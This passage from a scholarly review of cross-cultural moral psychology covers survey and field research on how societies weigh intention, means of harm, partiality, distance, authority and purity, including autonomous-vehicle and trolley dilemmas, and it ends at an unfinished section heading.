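Bigman and Gray tested the equality option only in the United States and the United Kingdom. They acknowledge that preferences may vary across cultures, but argue that forced choices would be poor at detecting a wish for equality anywhere. Bodenschatz and colleagues compared Germany with the United States and suggested studying China next. An Australian survey by Rafiee, in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), offers a random choice between victims but excludes dilemmas about age and other personal traits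 as discriminatory. Excluding them may be ethically sound, but it means the survey can't show whether Australians also consider such choices discriminatory.

No known study has offered a non-Western sample the option of treating people equally regardless of age, sex or status. The closest is by Takaguchi and colleagues, who surveyed 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan. Participants chose between cars that would always save pedestrians, always save the occupants, always save the greater number, or select at random between pedestrians and occupants. When asked which they would buy, at most about 8% of the British participants and 3% of the Japanese chose the random car. But this doesn't show that they thought a victim's place inside or outside the car should count, because anyone who wanted to ignore it could choose the car that saved the greater number.

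The countries did differ widely in the survey. In Japan, 56.9% of respondents chose the car that always saves pedestrians, compared with 23.4% in the United Kingdom, a gap of over 33 percentage points. In the Moral Machine, the share of choices favouring pedestrians varied by only about ten points across 130 countries. Both survey samples were convenience samples, so they may exaggerate the gap, but the format probably matters too, because a choice between fixed policies can turn a modest difference in the weight people give pedestrians into a large difference in their answers.

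The answers also changed with the question. When participants were asked to imagine a young relative who would often ride in the car, the share who wanted a car that saved its occupants rose from 15.6% to 40.2% among Japanese participants and from 23.4% to 57% among British participants.

Players around the world used the Moral Machine's sliders, so their answers could show whether people in different countries endorse different features. But Awad and colleagues report only the pooled answers. These don't show, for example, whether players in the Southern cluster would defend the strong preference for saving women found there, or whether most of them would reject it when using the slider.

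## Do intention and the way harm is done count everywhere?

Nobody in the Moral Machine's dilemmas means to kill anyone. In everyday life, people often want to know first whether someone meant to do harm, and psychologists have widely assumed that this is true in every society. How the person did the harm may also matter, such as whether they killed by acting or by failing to act, or by pushing the victim or by pulling a lever. Nearly all the early research on these features took place in large industrialised societies, but anthropologists have since put similar questions to hunter-gatherers, herders and village farmers.

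### Intention in ten societies

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues presented short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

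In each story a man hit someone, took another person's bag, poisoned the village well or ate a forbidden food. Every participant heard four stories. In one the man acted deliberately, and in another he acted by accident (he mistook the bag for his own, for example). The other two did not state his intention but gave him either a motive, such as seeing expensive things in the bag, or a reason not to act, such as seeing that it held nothing of value. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether he should be punished, and what others would think of him, each on a five-point scale.

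The three ratings moved together, and giving the man a motive had about the same effect as saying that he acted on purpose. The researchers therefore grouped the deliberate and motivated acts as "high intent" and the other two kinds as "low intent". Across the ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by five. If half of a group would call a low-intent act bad or very bad (odds of 1 to 1), about 83% would say the same of a high-intent act (5 to 1). From the same starting point, the figure would be 95% for theft, where the odds rose twentyfold, and 88% for poisoning the well, where they rose sevenfold. It would be only 60% for the forbidden food, and that effect fell just short of statistical significance.

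Of the ten societies, intention affected moral judgments most in the two Western ones, Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa. The effect of intention varied most between societies in the theft story and hardly at all in the forbidden food story, where it was small everywhere. In the theft and poisoning stories, intention mattered a great deal in the two Western societies and little or not at all to the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans.

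The researchers' statistical model implies that high intent would multiply the odds by between three and eight in about two thirds of societies, and that a society in which it had no effect would be very rare. Ten societies are too few to fix that range precisely, and the samples within them were small. Outside Yasawa, an average of 28 people took part in each society, so only about 14 of them heard the high-intent version of any one offence. Only a large effect would show up reliably in groups that small, so people in a society without a clear effect may still care about intention.

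The study in Yasawa had 66 participants, but their answers are hard to interpret for another reason. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (Cognition and Culture), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber suggests that the islanders may have thought they were supposed to point to the middle of the scale every time.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the islanders did make distinctions when Barrett and colleagues asked about excuses. In a second set of stories, a man hit someone in self-defence, to reach a bucket and put out a fire, because he was mentally ill, or because he wrongly believed he was breaking up a fight. In a fifth version, he believed that hitting a weak person would toughen that person up and that this was good. Self-defence and the fire greatly reduced blame in virtually every society, including Yasawa. People in Los Angeles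 and Storozhnitsa even praised the man who defended himself. Mental illness and the mistaken belief about the fight were strong excuses in those two places but no excuse on Yasawa. The man's unusual moral beliefs did not excuse him in any society.

The Yasawans may show this pattern because bystanders can see a fire or an attacker, but only the man knows what he believed.

### Fiji and the privacy of other minds

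Ethnographers have described Pacific communities where people avoid discussing what others think or want. When asked why, people there often say that nobody can truly know what is in another person's head, a belief researchers call Opacity of Mind. On Yasawa, people also consider a person's thoughts private and a poor subject for conversation.

In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues tested whether this norm against speculating about other minds affects moral judgment by comparing 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 Canadians and Americans. Indo-Fijians are descended from Indian labourers whom the British brought to Fiji. Like Yasawans, they have strong family ties and a sense of hierarchy, but they don't have the norm.

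The stories separated intention from outcome by including failed attempts, in which a man meant to do harm but none resulted, as well as intended harms and accidents. Participants were told what the man knew or wanted, so they didn't have to guess. The table shows how much worse each group judged intended harms and failed attempts than accidents, in points on a five-point scale. A negative number means the group judged accidents more harshly.

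| Compared with an accident | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended harm: how bad | 0.29 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| Intended harm: how much punishment | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.40 |
| Failed attempt: how bad | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Failed attempt: how much punishment | −0.15 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Only the Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts, though the difference was borderline for punishment. So they gave more weight to the outcome than to the intention, but they still judged intended harm worse than accidental harm. Intention affected their judgments about punishment almost exactly as much as it affected the North Americans'.

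Intention had the largest effects among the Indo-Fijians, who live in close-knit communities outside the West. This counts against the idea that collectivist cultures in general care less about intention. But comparisons between groups are less reliable than comparisons within one, because people in different places may use a rating scale differently.

Yasawans also saw the accidents as less accidental than the other groups did. When asked whether the man had acted on purpose or by accident, they placed his act about midway between the two. Some of their harshness may therefore come from doubting that it was an accident. McNamara and colleagues note that Yasawans believe in sorcery, which suggests a wider belief that someone's hidden intention can cause an event that seems beyond anyone's control.

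A second experiment tested whether Yasawans would give intention more weight after being prompted to think about thoughts. Before each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would and would not want from them. After listing thoughts, Yasawans wanted failed attempts punished more severely than after listing actions, by nearly a full point on the scale, and they now wanted more punishment for failed attempts than for accidents. The Canadians' answers did not change significantly.

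McNamara and colleagues conclude that the islanders can use intention as a reason but don't usually have it in mind. But the exercise also included a question about whether God would reward or punish people for their thoughts, which could suggest that a bad intention deserves punishment. The researchers aimed for only about 30 judgments in each condition, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

People can pay close attention to what others are thinking even where a norm discourages speculating about it. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, discuss the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, who say that other minds are unknowable. In legal disputes, the Ku Waru almost never claim to know what someone was thinking, and argue that only God could know why a person acted. Yet Ku Waru parents and children mention lying and deceit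 far more often than North American families do. Barrett and Saxe suggest that the Ku Waru are especially alert to what others might be hiding. If so, a Ku Waru villager might excuse a genuine accident but refuse to take the culprit's word that it was one.

### When people set intention aside

In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015), who have lived for long periods in villages in Madagascar, describe asking a few villagers about a case much like Maria's drill, in which someone breaks a neighbour's bucket. The villagers said that the culprit would have to replace the bucket whether or not he broke it on purpose. If he had stumbled over it, he would apologise and offer a new one. If he had kicked it over on purpose, there would be a fight, and the owner would take him to the village assembly, which might make him pay extra. In this case, intention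 strongly affected whether the culprit deserved punishment but not whether he owed a bucket.

The same villagers seem to ignore intention when they talk about incest. They believe it causes crops to fail, canoes to overturn and children to die, even if the couple did not know they were related. These disasters strike innocent people, and the community has to share the cost of the rituals that put things right. An ethnographer who recorded only these beliefs might conclude that Malagasy people don't care what a wrongdoer intended.

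Astuti and Bloch therefore told a couple of villagers about a brother and sister who were separated at birth, met as adults and had sex without knowing they were related. The villagers said that the pair were not at fault, since they had not intended to commit incest, but that terrible misfortune would still fall on their children and families. Astuti and Bloch argue that people stop focusing on blame because incest seems to threaten kinship, and so the whole basis of society.

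Intention also matters for food taboos, though less clearly than for the bucket. Fifteen adults heard about an abandoned child who was raised by strangers and didn't know about his birth family's taboo on pork or chicken. Eighty per cent said the taboo would not affect him, because he didn't know about it. The others thought he would fall ill or go mad after eating the food. The sample is small, and much of the Malagasy evidence comes from informal conversation, but it shows how the same people can seem to ignore intention or care about it, depending on the question.

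Barrett and Saxe find similar exceptions in many places. Curtin and colleagues reviewed historical ethnographies and found some form of strict liability, in which a person must pay or suffer for a harm even if it was unintended, in 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information. It usually applied to killing. Barrett and Saxe reply that such rules often exist to compensate the victim's family, and that the same societies usually distinguish accidents from deliberate harm in other cases. For example, Curtin and colleagues class the Igbo of Nigeria as an intermediate case, but another scholar reports that the Igbo distinguish murder from manslaughter.

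Americans also set intention aside in some cases. Under American law, the owner of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the owner was. American adults without legal training tend to ignore intention when someone breaks a speed limit, and they think accident victims should be compensated even if nobody meant any harm. Like the Malagasy villagers, they treat whether someone should pay for damage as a separate question from whether that person deserves punishment.

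### Does any society ignore intention altogether?

None of the societies in these studies ignores intention altogether. Barrett and colleagues accept that reasons for acting play some part in moral judgment in every society, though the part varies. They reject the stronger claim that people in every society take these reasons into account in most moral judgments, especially about harm. Even on Yasawa, people treated self-defence as an excuse, and McNamara and colleagues later found that Yasawans judge intended harm more harshly than accidents.

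Barrett and Saxe go further and argue that the variation lies more between contexts within each society than between societies. Barrett led the 2016 study, so he is partly reinterpreting his own data. They point out that the interaction between society and type of offence accounted for about twice as much variation as that between society and intention. But the first interaction measures how much societies disagree about which offences are worst, and it would be just as large if intention had the same effect everywhere.

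A better comparison is between societies and offences. The effect of intention varied almost as much by offence (variance of 0.25) as by society (0.26), and a further 0.23 came from particular combinations of the two. These figures support Barrett and Saxe's claim that context matters, but they are also consistent with real differences between societies.

The evidence shows that societies differ in how much weight they give to intention in general. They may also differ in whether intention is relevant at all, but only for particular offences and judgments. An honest mistake is a good excuse for hitting someone in Los Angeles and apparently no excuse on Yasawa, so it is a contested feature in that case. It may also be contested when someone puts something harmful in the village well. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who rely on scarce water may regard putting anything in the supply as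 reckless, and so blame a man who thought the substance was safe. If so, they agree with Californians that carelessness is wrong but have a stricter view of what counts as careless.

### Means and physical force in 42 countries

For the way harm is done, most of the evidence comes from trolley dilemmas, in which one person's death would save several others. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers to three of them from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, which had a separate mode for these classic cases. Each of the 42 countries supplied at least 200 people who answered all three. In every case a trolley is about to kill five workers, and visitors chose what a man in blue should do:

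- **Switch:** he can divert the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one worker. The death is a side effect, because the five would be just as safe if the other track were empty.
- **Loop:** he can divert it onto a track where it will hit one worker, whose body will stop it from reaching the five. The death now seems to be a means of saving them.
- **Footbridge:** he can push a large man in front of the trolley so that his body stops it. The death is again a means, and the man in blue also has to use physical force.

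On average across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. In an earlier project covering 19 countries, two seemed to be exceptions, with slightly more people choosing the sacrifice in Loop than in Switch. Neither result was statistically significant, and the samples were small (a median of 39 people per dilemma), so chance is a likely explanation.

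Everyone in the 2020 study answered all three dilemmas, so they could have made their answers match, as the students who judged both Chip and Tyrone did. Yet at least 30% of participants in the average country answered Switch and Footbridge differently, although the same number of lives was at stake. They would therefore be less likely to dismiss the difference as a mistake, though nobody asked them whether it should count.

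The drop from Switch to Loop roughly measures how much it matters to people that a death is a means. It averaged about nine percentage points and varied little among countries with large samples. This suggests that whether a death is a means has similar relevance and weight across countries, at least among people who use such websites. The figure may understate the effect, since many people find it hard to say whether the worker's death in Loop is intended or merely foreseen.

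The drop from Loop to Footbridge was about 21 points, and this one differed a good deal between countries, even those with the largest samples. Physical force therefore seems to be relevant in all 42 countries but to have more weight in some than in others. (Footbridge also changes who dies and where he is standing, so force may not account for the whole drop.)

As with the car dilemmas, the visitors were not typical of their countries, and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. This could affect how many accepted each sacrifice. It is less likely to explain why acceptance of the sacrifices followed the same order in 42 countries, though people who never use such websites might order them differently.

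### Why some countries accept sacrifice less

Countries also differed in how readily people accepted a sacrifice of any kind. Americans were among the most willing in the West, while people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East. Awad and colleagues warn that studies comparing only these countries may have exaggerated the gap between East and West.

They propose that part of the explanation is relational mobility, how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Other research has found that people have less trust in someone who endorses sacrificing one person to save several. Endorsing the sacrifice is therefore riskier where friendships last for life and are hard to replace. People there may hide the opinion, or come to find the sacrifice unthinkable.

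Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with accepting the sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The correlations remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, wealth and religiosity. They were strongest within Asia, at 0.83 to 0.95, but the reported p-values imply that those figures come from only about six countries.

The theory could easily have predicted the opposite because, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge, people who have to compete for new friends might be under more pressure to seem trustworthy. Researchers had also tested the effect on trust only in Western societies with high relational mobility. In a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Iyad Rahwan, one of the study's researchers, said it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

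Relational mobility correlates with acceptance of all three sacrifices, so it mainly helps explain why people in some countries are more reluctant overall. It doesn't explain why the extra reluctance to push someone varies between countries.

Evidence from small communities fits the theory poorly. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) studied a close-knit village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. The villagers accepted sacrifices more often than people in almost any of the 42 countries. One might expect the opposite, because neighbours there depend on each other and many are related, which gives them reason to avoid opinions that would make others trust them less. However, nobody measured relational mobility in the village.

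Many villagers explained their answers by the burden on the community. One said of five deaths, "It's a lot of work to bury all of them." Others mentioned the children five dead men would leave behind.

Winking and Koster contrast them with the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia. In a study by Sorokowski and colleagues, the Yali rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five. According to those researchers, they feared that the dead man's relatives would take revenge. A person who refuses for that reason may not object to killing one man to save five, but may expect the killing to lead to more deaths.

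### Acting, omitting and pushing in two villages

The Nicaraguan study also tested whether the way harm is done matters to people whom online surveys don't reach. Winking and Koster added versions with a cattle stampede, which was more familiar to the villagers than a trolley. In the first of two experiments, 95 people said what they would do. In the stampede stories, 94% said they would close a gate to send the cattle towards one man instead of five, but only 62% said they would push a man into the cattle's path. The gap in the trolley stories was smaller, at 94% against 78%, and could be due to chance.

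In the second experiment, 120 villagers rated what someone else had done, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Pushing now made little difference. Diverting the trolley scored 3.70 and pushing the man 3.64, while closing the gate scored 3.68 and pushing someone into the stampede 3.44. Neither gap was statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect less than a third the size of one Hauser and colleagues reported, so pushing can't have mattered nearly as much as it did in their study.

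The villagers may be reluctant to push a man themselves but not think worse of someone who does. But their answers were not very stable. Among those who took part in both rounds of the first experiment, the share who refused to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. The most cautious interpretation is that the villagers give some moral weight to pushing a man to his death, but less than people in most places do.

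Neither experiment could separate physical contact from using a death as a means, because anyone who pushed the man also used him to save the others. Winking and Koster describe an earlier study by Abarbanell and Hauser in which the same combination made a difference in a rural Maya community in Mexico. So far, the evidence on means and contact suggests that societies differ in how much weight they give these features.

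The distinction between causing harm and allowing it is the best candidate for a feature that is morally relevant in some societies but not in others. Many people in industrialised societies judge it worse to cause a death by acting than to let one happen. Winking and Koster tested this with a story about a man whose body would stop a truck from hitting five pedestrians. In one version a bystander calls him into the road, and in the other the bystander sees him about to step out and says nothing. The villagers gave calling him 3.58 and staying silent 3.51. In the stampede version, the scores were 3.68 and 3.53. Both times they judged acting slightly less bad than failing to act, the opposite of the usual finding, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

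Abarbanell and Hauser's Maya participants did not distinguish between acting and omitting either, although they considered both bad while the Nicaraguan villagers considered both good. Abarbanell and Hauser suggest that people in a close-knit community imagine the characters as people who know each other. They draw on Haidt and Baron's finding that participants judged harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions between strangers, but not between friends. If this explanation is right, the villagers and the city dwellers may hold the same principle but picture different cases.

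These two villages are weak evidence that cultures differ in which features they treat as morally relevant. The Nicaraguan experiment would probably have detected an effect of the size typical in earlier research, but could have missed a smaller one. The effect is not always large elsewhere, since players in the Moral Machine's nearest equivalent only slightly preferred staying on course to swerving.

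## Do relationship, place, authority and purity count everywhere?

Abarbanell and Hauser explain their Maya results by whether the characters know each other. A relationship can also matter more directly, by giving someone a duty that conflicts with a general rule.

### Friends, relatives and strangers

In *Culture and moral judgment* (1992), the psychologists Joan Miller and David Bersoff gave Indians and Americans stories in which a duty to a friend or relative conflicted with justice. In one, Ben is taking the rings to his best friend's wedding when a thief steals his wallet. He can arrive in time only if he steals a train ticket from a stranger. Most Indians put the duty to the friend or relative first, while most Americans put justice first.

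Friendship may count in the United States as well as in India, since an American who wants Ben to leave the ticket alone may still think he is letting his friend down. The two groups may also disagree about what kind of claim a friend has. In an earlier study with Harwood (1990), Miller and Bersoff found that North Americans mostly saw helping someone as a personal choice, while almost all the Indian participants saw it as a moral obligation. Delivering the rings is a poor excuse for theft if it is only a kindness, but if it is a duty, Ben has two duties and must break one of them. The Indian participants in the earlier study felt obliged to help strangers as well as friends, so Indian participants' sympathy for Ben needn't mean they disregarded the ticket's owner.

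A much larger survey has since measured partiality, the tendency to favour people close to oneself, in 60 countries. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports answers from 63,788 people in nationally representative samples. Respondents imagined dividing the local equivalent of $1,000 between a random stranger from their own country and someone closer to them, who was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or a person who shared their religion or ethnic background. Both recipients had the same standard of living, and respondents could keep none of the money. In another question, they divided the money between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world, because preferring compatriots is also a form of partiality.

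On average, people gave about 63% of the money to the person closer to them. They split the money equally in half of all decisions and gave the closer person everything in 15%. People favoured family more than any other group in 55 of the 60 countries.

Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to relate these shares to the weight that people give to each recipient. It assumes that an extra dollar does less good the more a person already has (technically, that utility is logarithmic). The best share for the closer person is then:

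share = weight of closer person / (weight of closer person + weight of stranger)

A share of 63.4% implies that the closer person counts about 1.7 times as much as the stranger. In China, India and Israel, people gave only about 26% to the more distant person, a ratio of about 2.8. In Ethiopia they gave 46%, a ratio of about 1.2. The exact ratios depend on the model, but the average respondent favoured the closer person in all 60 countries.

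The survey also comes close to measuring endorsed relevance. The researchers asked a random half of respondents to divide the money in the way they thought morally right. This lowered the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points, so most people who favour their friends and relatives apparently think they should. Telling some of these respondents to assume both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference, which suggests they weren't favouring their friends just because they thought their friends were better people.

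People disagree about this within countries too. Roughly a quarter of respondents always split the money equally, and the country a person lives in explains only 8.4% of the variation between individuals. Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error. The researchers found strong signs that many people who gave more to the stranger had misunderstood the question or had their answer recorded backwards, so they reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents. Most of their findings were similar without this correction.

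People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less impartial (a correlation of −0.24 between income and impartiality, just short of significance), contrary to a common belief that they are unusually impartial. Graduates gave strangers slightly more than non-graduates did in rich Western countries, but slightly less in low- and middle-income countries. A study that recruited only graduates would therefore overstate how impartial the West is compared with poorer countries.

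Dividing a windfall is an easier case than Ben's because nobody has a prior right to the money. Someone could give $900 to her brother and $100 to a stranger, and still expect her brother to return a stolen ticket. The survey shows that people nearly everywhere think closeness should count when sharing things. It doesn't show whether they think closeness can also excuse breaking a rule, which Miller and Bersoff's participants disagreed about.

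### Wrongs that are distant or approved by a leader

Psychologists who follow Elliot Turiel distinguish moral rules from conventions by asking whether the rule depends on place and authority. On this view, people think hitting someone without provocation is wrong in every country, whatever the authorities say. Wearing a school uniform is a convention, because pupils accept that another school can have different rules.

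Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested a rival hypothesis they call moral parochialism, which is that people condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local leader approves of it. They argue that the benefits of condemning a wrongdoer, such as a better reputation and protection from being wronged oneself, are mostly local.

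Researchers read seven stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. In one, a man steals a stranger's money; in another, a man beats his wife without provocation; and in a third, a man bribes a witness to blame an innocent person. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again as if a leader had called it "not bad", as if it had happened long ago, and as if it had happened far away in another society.

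Distance in time and distance in space both reduced condemnation in all seven societies. A leader's approval did so in four, with weaker trends in the same direction in the other three. But these results don't show how many people changed their answers. Piazza and Sousa (2016) calculated this from the same data in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*. The table uses their figures to show the percentage of answers that became less severe, with the percentage that changed from bad to neutral or good in brackets.

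| Society | Leader approves | Long ago | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' (Bolivia) | 31 (12) | 41 (23) | 33 (16) |
| Shuar (Ecuador) | 20 (6) | 22 (8) | 25 (8) |
| Karo Batak (Indonesia) | 30 (4) | 33 (9) | 37 (9) |
| Sursurunga (Melanesia) | 17 (4) | 19 (3) | 18 (2) |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 25 (13) | 25 (14) | 27 (17) |
| Storozhnitsa (Ukraine) | 31 (2) | 44 (11) | 43 (12) |
| California | 19 (14) | 19 (10) | 20 (11) |

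In every society, most answers stayed the same or became harsher. Piazza and Sousa conclude that people generally see an unjust act as wrong everywhere, whatever a leader says. Those who do change their minds may think the facts are different. For example, if a respected leader says that beating a wife was not bad, some people may assume he knows something about the case that they don't. *Folk Moral Objectivism* offers some support for Piazza and Sousa's view, since people in its experiments were much more likely to treat an act as objectively wrong when it involved injustice.

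Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, reply that their hypothesis predicts only that people will condemn distant wrongs less, not that they will excuse them. When they reduced the scale to "wrong" and "not wrong", as Piazza and Sousa preferred, they still found the pattern in six of the seven societies. They also argue that the right comparison is between people who became less severe and people who became more severe. By their count, the less severe group was over four times as large when a leader approved of the act, over nine times as large when the act happened long ago, and over eleven times as large when it happened far away.

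These ratios may overstate the effect. Piazza and Sousa's percentages work out to only about three softer answers for every harsher one. The reply averages across societies, and if it did so by averaging each society's ratio, a society with hardly any harsher answers would have raised the result a great deal. The scale also had only two grades of condemnation, so anyone who began at "extremely bad" could become more lenient but not harsher. Even careless second answers could therefore have produced more softening than hardening.

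Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, repeated six of the stories with 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles, using a nine-point scale on which 1 was extremely bad and 5 was neutral. The average rating began at about 2.0 in both cities. When the act was distant or a leader approved, it rose to between 2.2 and 2.4 in Los Angeles and between 2.4 and 2.6 in Seoul, so people still considered the acts bad, but slightly less so. These ratings also began near the end of the scale, so careless answers could again have raised the averages. However, careless answers would probably have affected all six stories, and in Seoul a leader's approval had no effect on three of them.

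Distance mattered more in Seoul than in Los Angeles. The researchers had thought it might, because East Asians tend to explain behaviour by a person's circumstances, while Westerners tend to point to character. On a nine-point scale where higher numbers meant blaming the situation more, Seoul scored 7.1 and Los Angeles 3.4. But within each city, people who blamed the situation more were not consistently more lenient, so blaming the situation probably doesn't explain why distance mattered more in Seoul.

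Both studies asked each person about every version, so those who changed their answers may well have thought the difference mattered. Fessler and colleagues can't rule out that some were instead reporting what people in the other place or time would have thought. Either way, the disagreement is mostly within societies. In all seven, a minority treated distance or a leader's approval as making an unjust act less bad.

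### Offences that hurt nobody

People can also disagree about whether an act has to hurt someone to be wrong. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal moral obligations, including a rule that forbids widows to eat fish. Turiel and his colleagues replied that people there see harm in breaking this rule. Residents believe that fish will stimulate a widow's sexual appetite, and that she will act on it and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans might also object to a widow eating fish if they believed this.

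In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias tried to get around this objection with stories about private acts that were offensive but harmless. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The researchers asked whether anyone was hurt, to check whether participants agreed that the acts were harmless.

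The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the wealthier and more westernised south. In each city, they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of high social status, and the same numbers of low status. The high-status adults were university students, while the low-status adults included maids, gardeners and people at night school. The table shows how often adults said that someone should stop or punish the person in the story, and how often they said that the act would be wrong even in a country where it was customary.

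| City | Stop or punish: low status | Stop or punish: students | Wrong everywhere: low status | Wrong everywhere: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 63% | 35% | 70% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre | 57% | 34% | 64% | 29% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 19% | 63% | 14% |

Social class made far more difference than city, which Haidt has described as unexpected. Students in Recife answered more like students in Philadelphia than like poorer people in their own city. Among children, city also mattered a great deal. High-status children called the acts universally wrong in 82% of cases in Recife, 58% in Porto Alegre and 25% in Philadelphia.

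Perceived harm doesn't seem to explain these differences. Adults named a victim other than the person in the story in only 13% of cases, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned harm of any kind. Haidt and colleagues then excluded every answer in which the participant saw harm or said the act wouldn't bother them. Among the remaining answers, poorer adults in Recife still called the acts wrong everywhere 76% of the time, compared with 33% for students. In Philadelphia the figures were 60% and 10%.

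The groups also seemed to judge the acts for different reasons. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether a person was bothered by an act matched their judgment of whether it was universally wrong in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for whether they saw harm in it. In the mostly permissive groups, seeing harm matched that judgment more often than being bothered did, at 66% compared with 55%.

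The check on harm is limited, since a person can accept that nobody was hurt in one story and still oppose the act because it usually hurts someone. That reasoning is most plausible for a story about a brother and sister who secretly kiss, the only one in which a majority of adults mentioned some possible harm, and less plausible for one about a woman cleaning her bathroom with a flag.

Some of the class difference may also reflect a general reluctance to criticise other countries. One comparison story was about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. In Recife, only 50% of the students said this would be wrong in a country where it was customary, compared with 83% of the poorer adults. The question about stopping or punishing avoids this problem. Students in all three cities were at least as willing as poorer adults to stop or punish the girl, but much less willing to interfere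 with the harmless acts.

Each group had only 30 people, and class overlapped with other differences. In Philadelphia, for example, all the high-status participants were white and all the low-status participants were Black. But the class difference was also large in Porto Alegre, where everyone interviewed was white.

Few participants talked about purity, although later writers often cite this study as evidence about it. Only 12% of adults' reasons concerned disgust, sin, human dignity or the natural order, and these were most prominent in the chicken story. Poorer adults more often mentioned respect or duty, or restated the rule. The students in Philadelphia appealed to harm, rights or freedom 59% of the time. The study is therefore stronger evidence that some groups condemn harmless acts than that they do so because the acts are impure.

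### Two lists of moral concerns

Haidt and others later developed moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere start with a few basic moral concerns that their culture strengthens or weakens. In *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to revise the theory's questionnaire, which measures these concerns by asking people how well various statements describe them. The revised version covers care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. The original treated equality and proportionality as a single concern, fairness.

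The researchers gave the new questionnaire to 3,902 people in 19 populations and found that it measured the six concerns reasonably well across cultures. This suggests that people in very different places recognise all six. The populations differed in how strongly they held each concern and in how closely each was tied to the others. In an earlier online survey, Jesse Graham and colleagues found only small differences between Asian and Western respondents, though people who fill in questionnaires online may differ less across countries than their compatriots do.

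Agreeing with a statement about purity is weaker evidence than condemning a particular act, because two people who both say purity matters to them may have different acts in mind, such as eating pork and watching pornography.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) took a different approach. Their theory, morality as cooperation, holds that moral rules exist to solve the problems of living and working together. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

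The researchers searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of these behaviours. They found 962, and all but one were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired someone who stole openly, because it showed he wasn't afraid of others. Even there, two items on the list may have conflicted, with bravery outweighing respect for property.

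The test was easy to pass, which makes the result of 961 out of 962 less striking. The study checked only whether people considered each behaviour good, and a society that disapproved of helping relatives or returning favours would be surprising. The accounts didn't mention all seven behaviours in every society. When an account left one out, people may not have cared about it, or the ethnographer may not have asked. The study also didn't measure how much weight people gave each behaviour.

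The two lists overlap on loyalty, authority and fairness but differ on purity, which is not a separate item among Curry and colleagues' seven behaviours. Many of the people Haidt and colleagues interviewed thought someone should stop or punish a family that eats its dead dog, even though such a family has not failed to cooperate with anyone.

Neither list is enough to decide what Ben should do at the station. Curry and colleagues' list includes both standing by a friend and respecting a stranger's property, and people in India and the United States could approve of both but still disagree about whether he should take the ticket.

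## How much of the reported variation is variation in moral relevance?

Indians and Americans may disagree about Ben's train ticket because they give different weight to friendship. But the researchers may also have interviewed different kinds of people in the two countries, the question may have meant something different in each language, or the two groups may have had different beliefs about what happens at a wedding when the rings don't arrive. Sampling, measurement and beliefs about facts could each explain some of the reported differences between societies.

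### Who takes part in the studies

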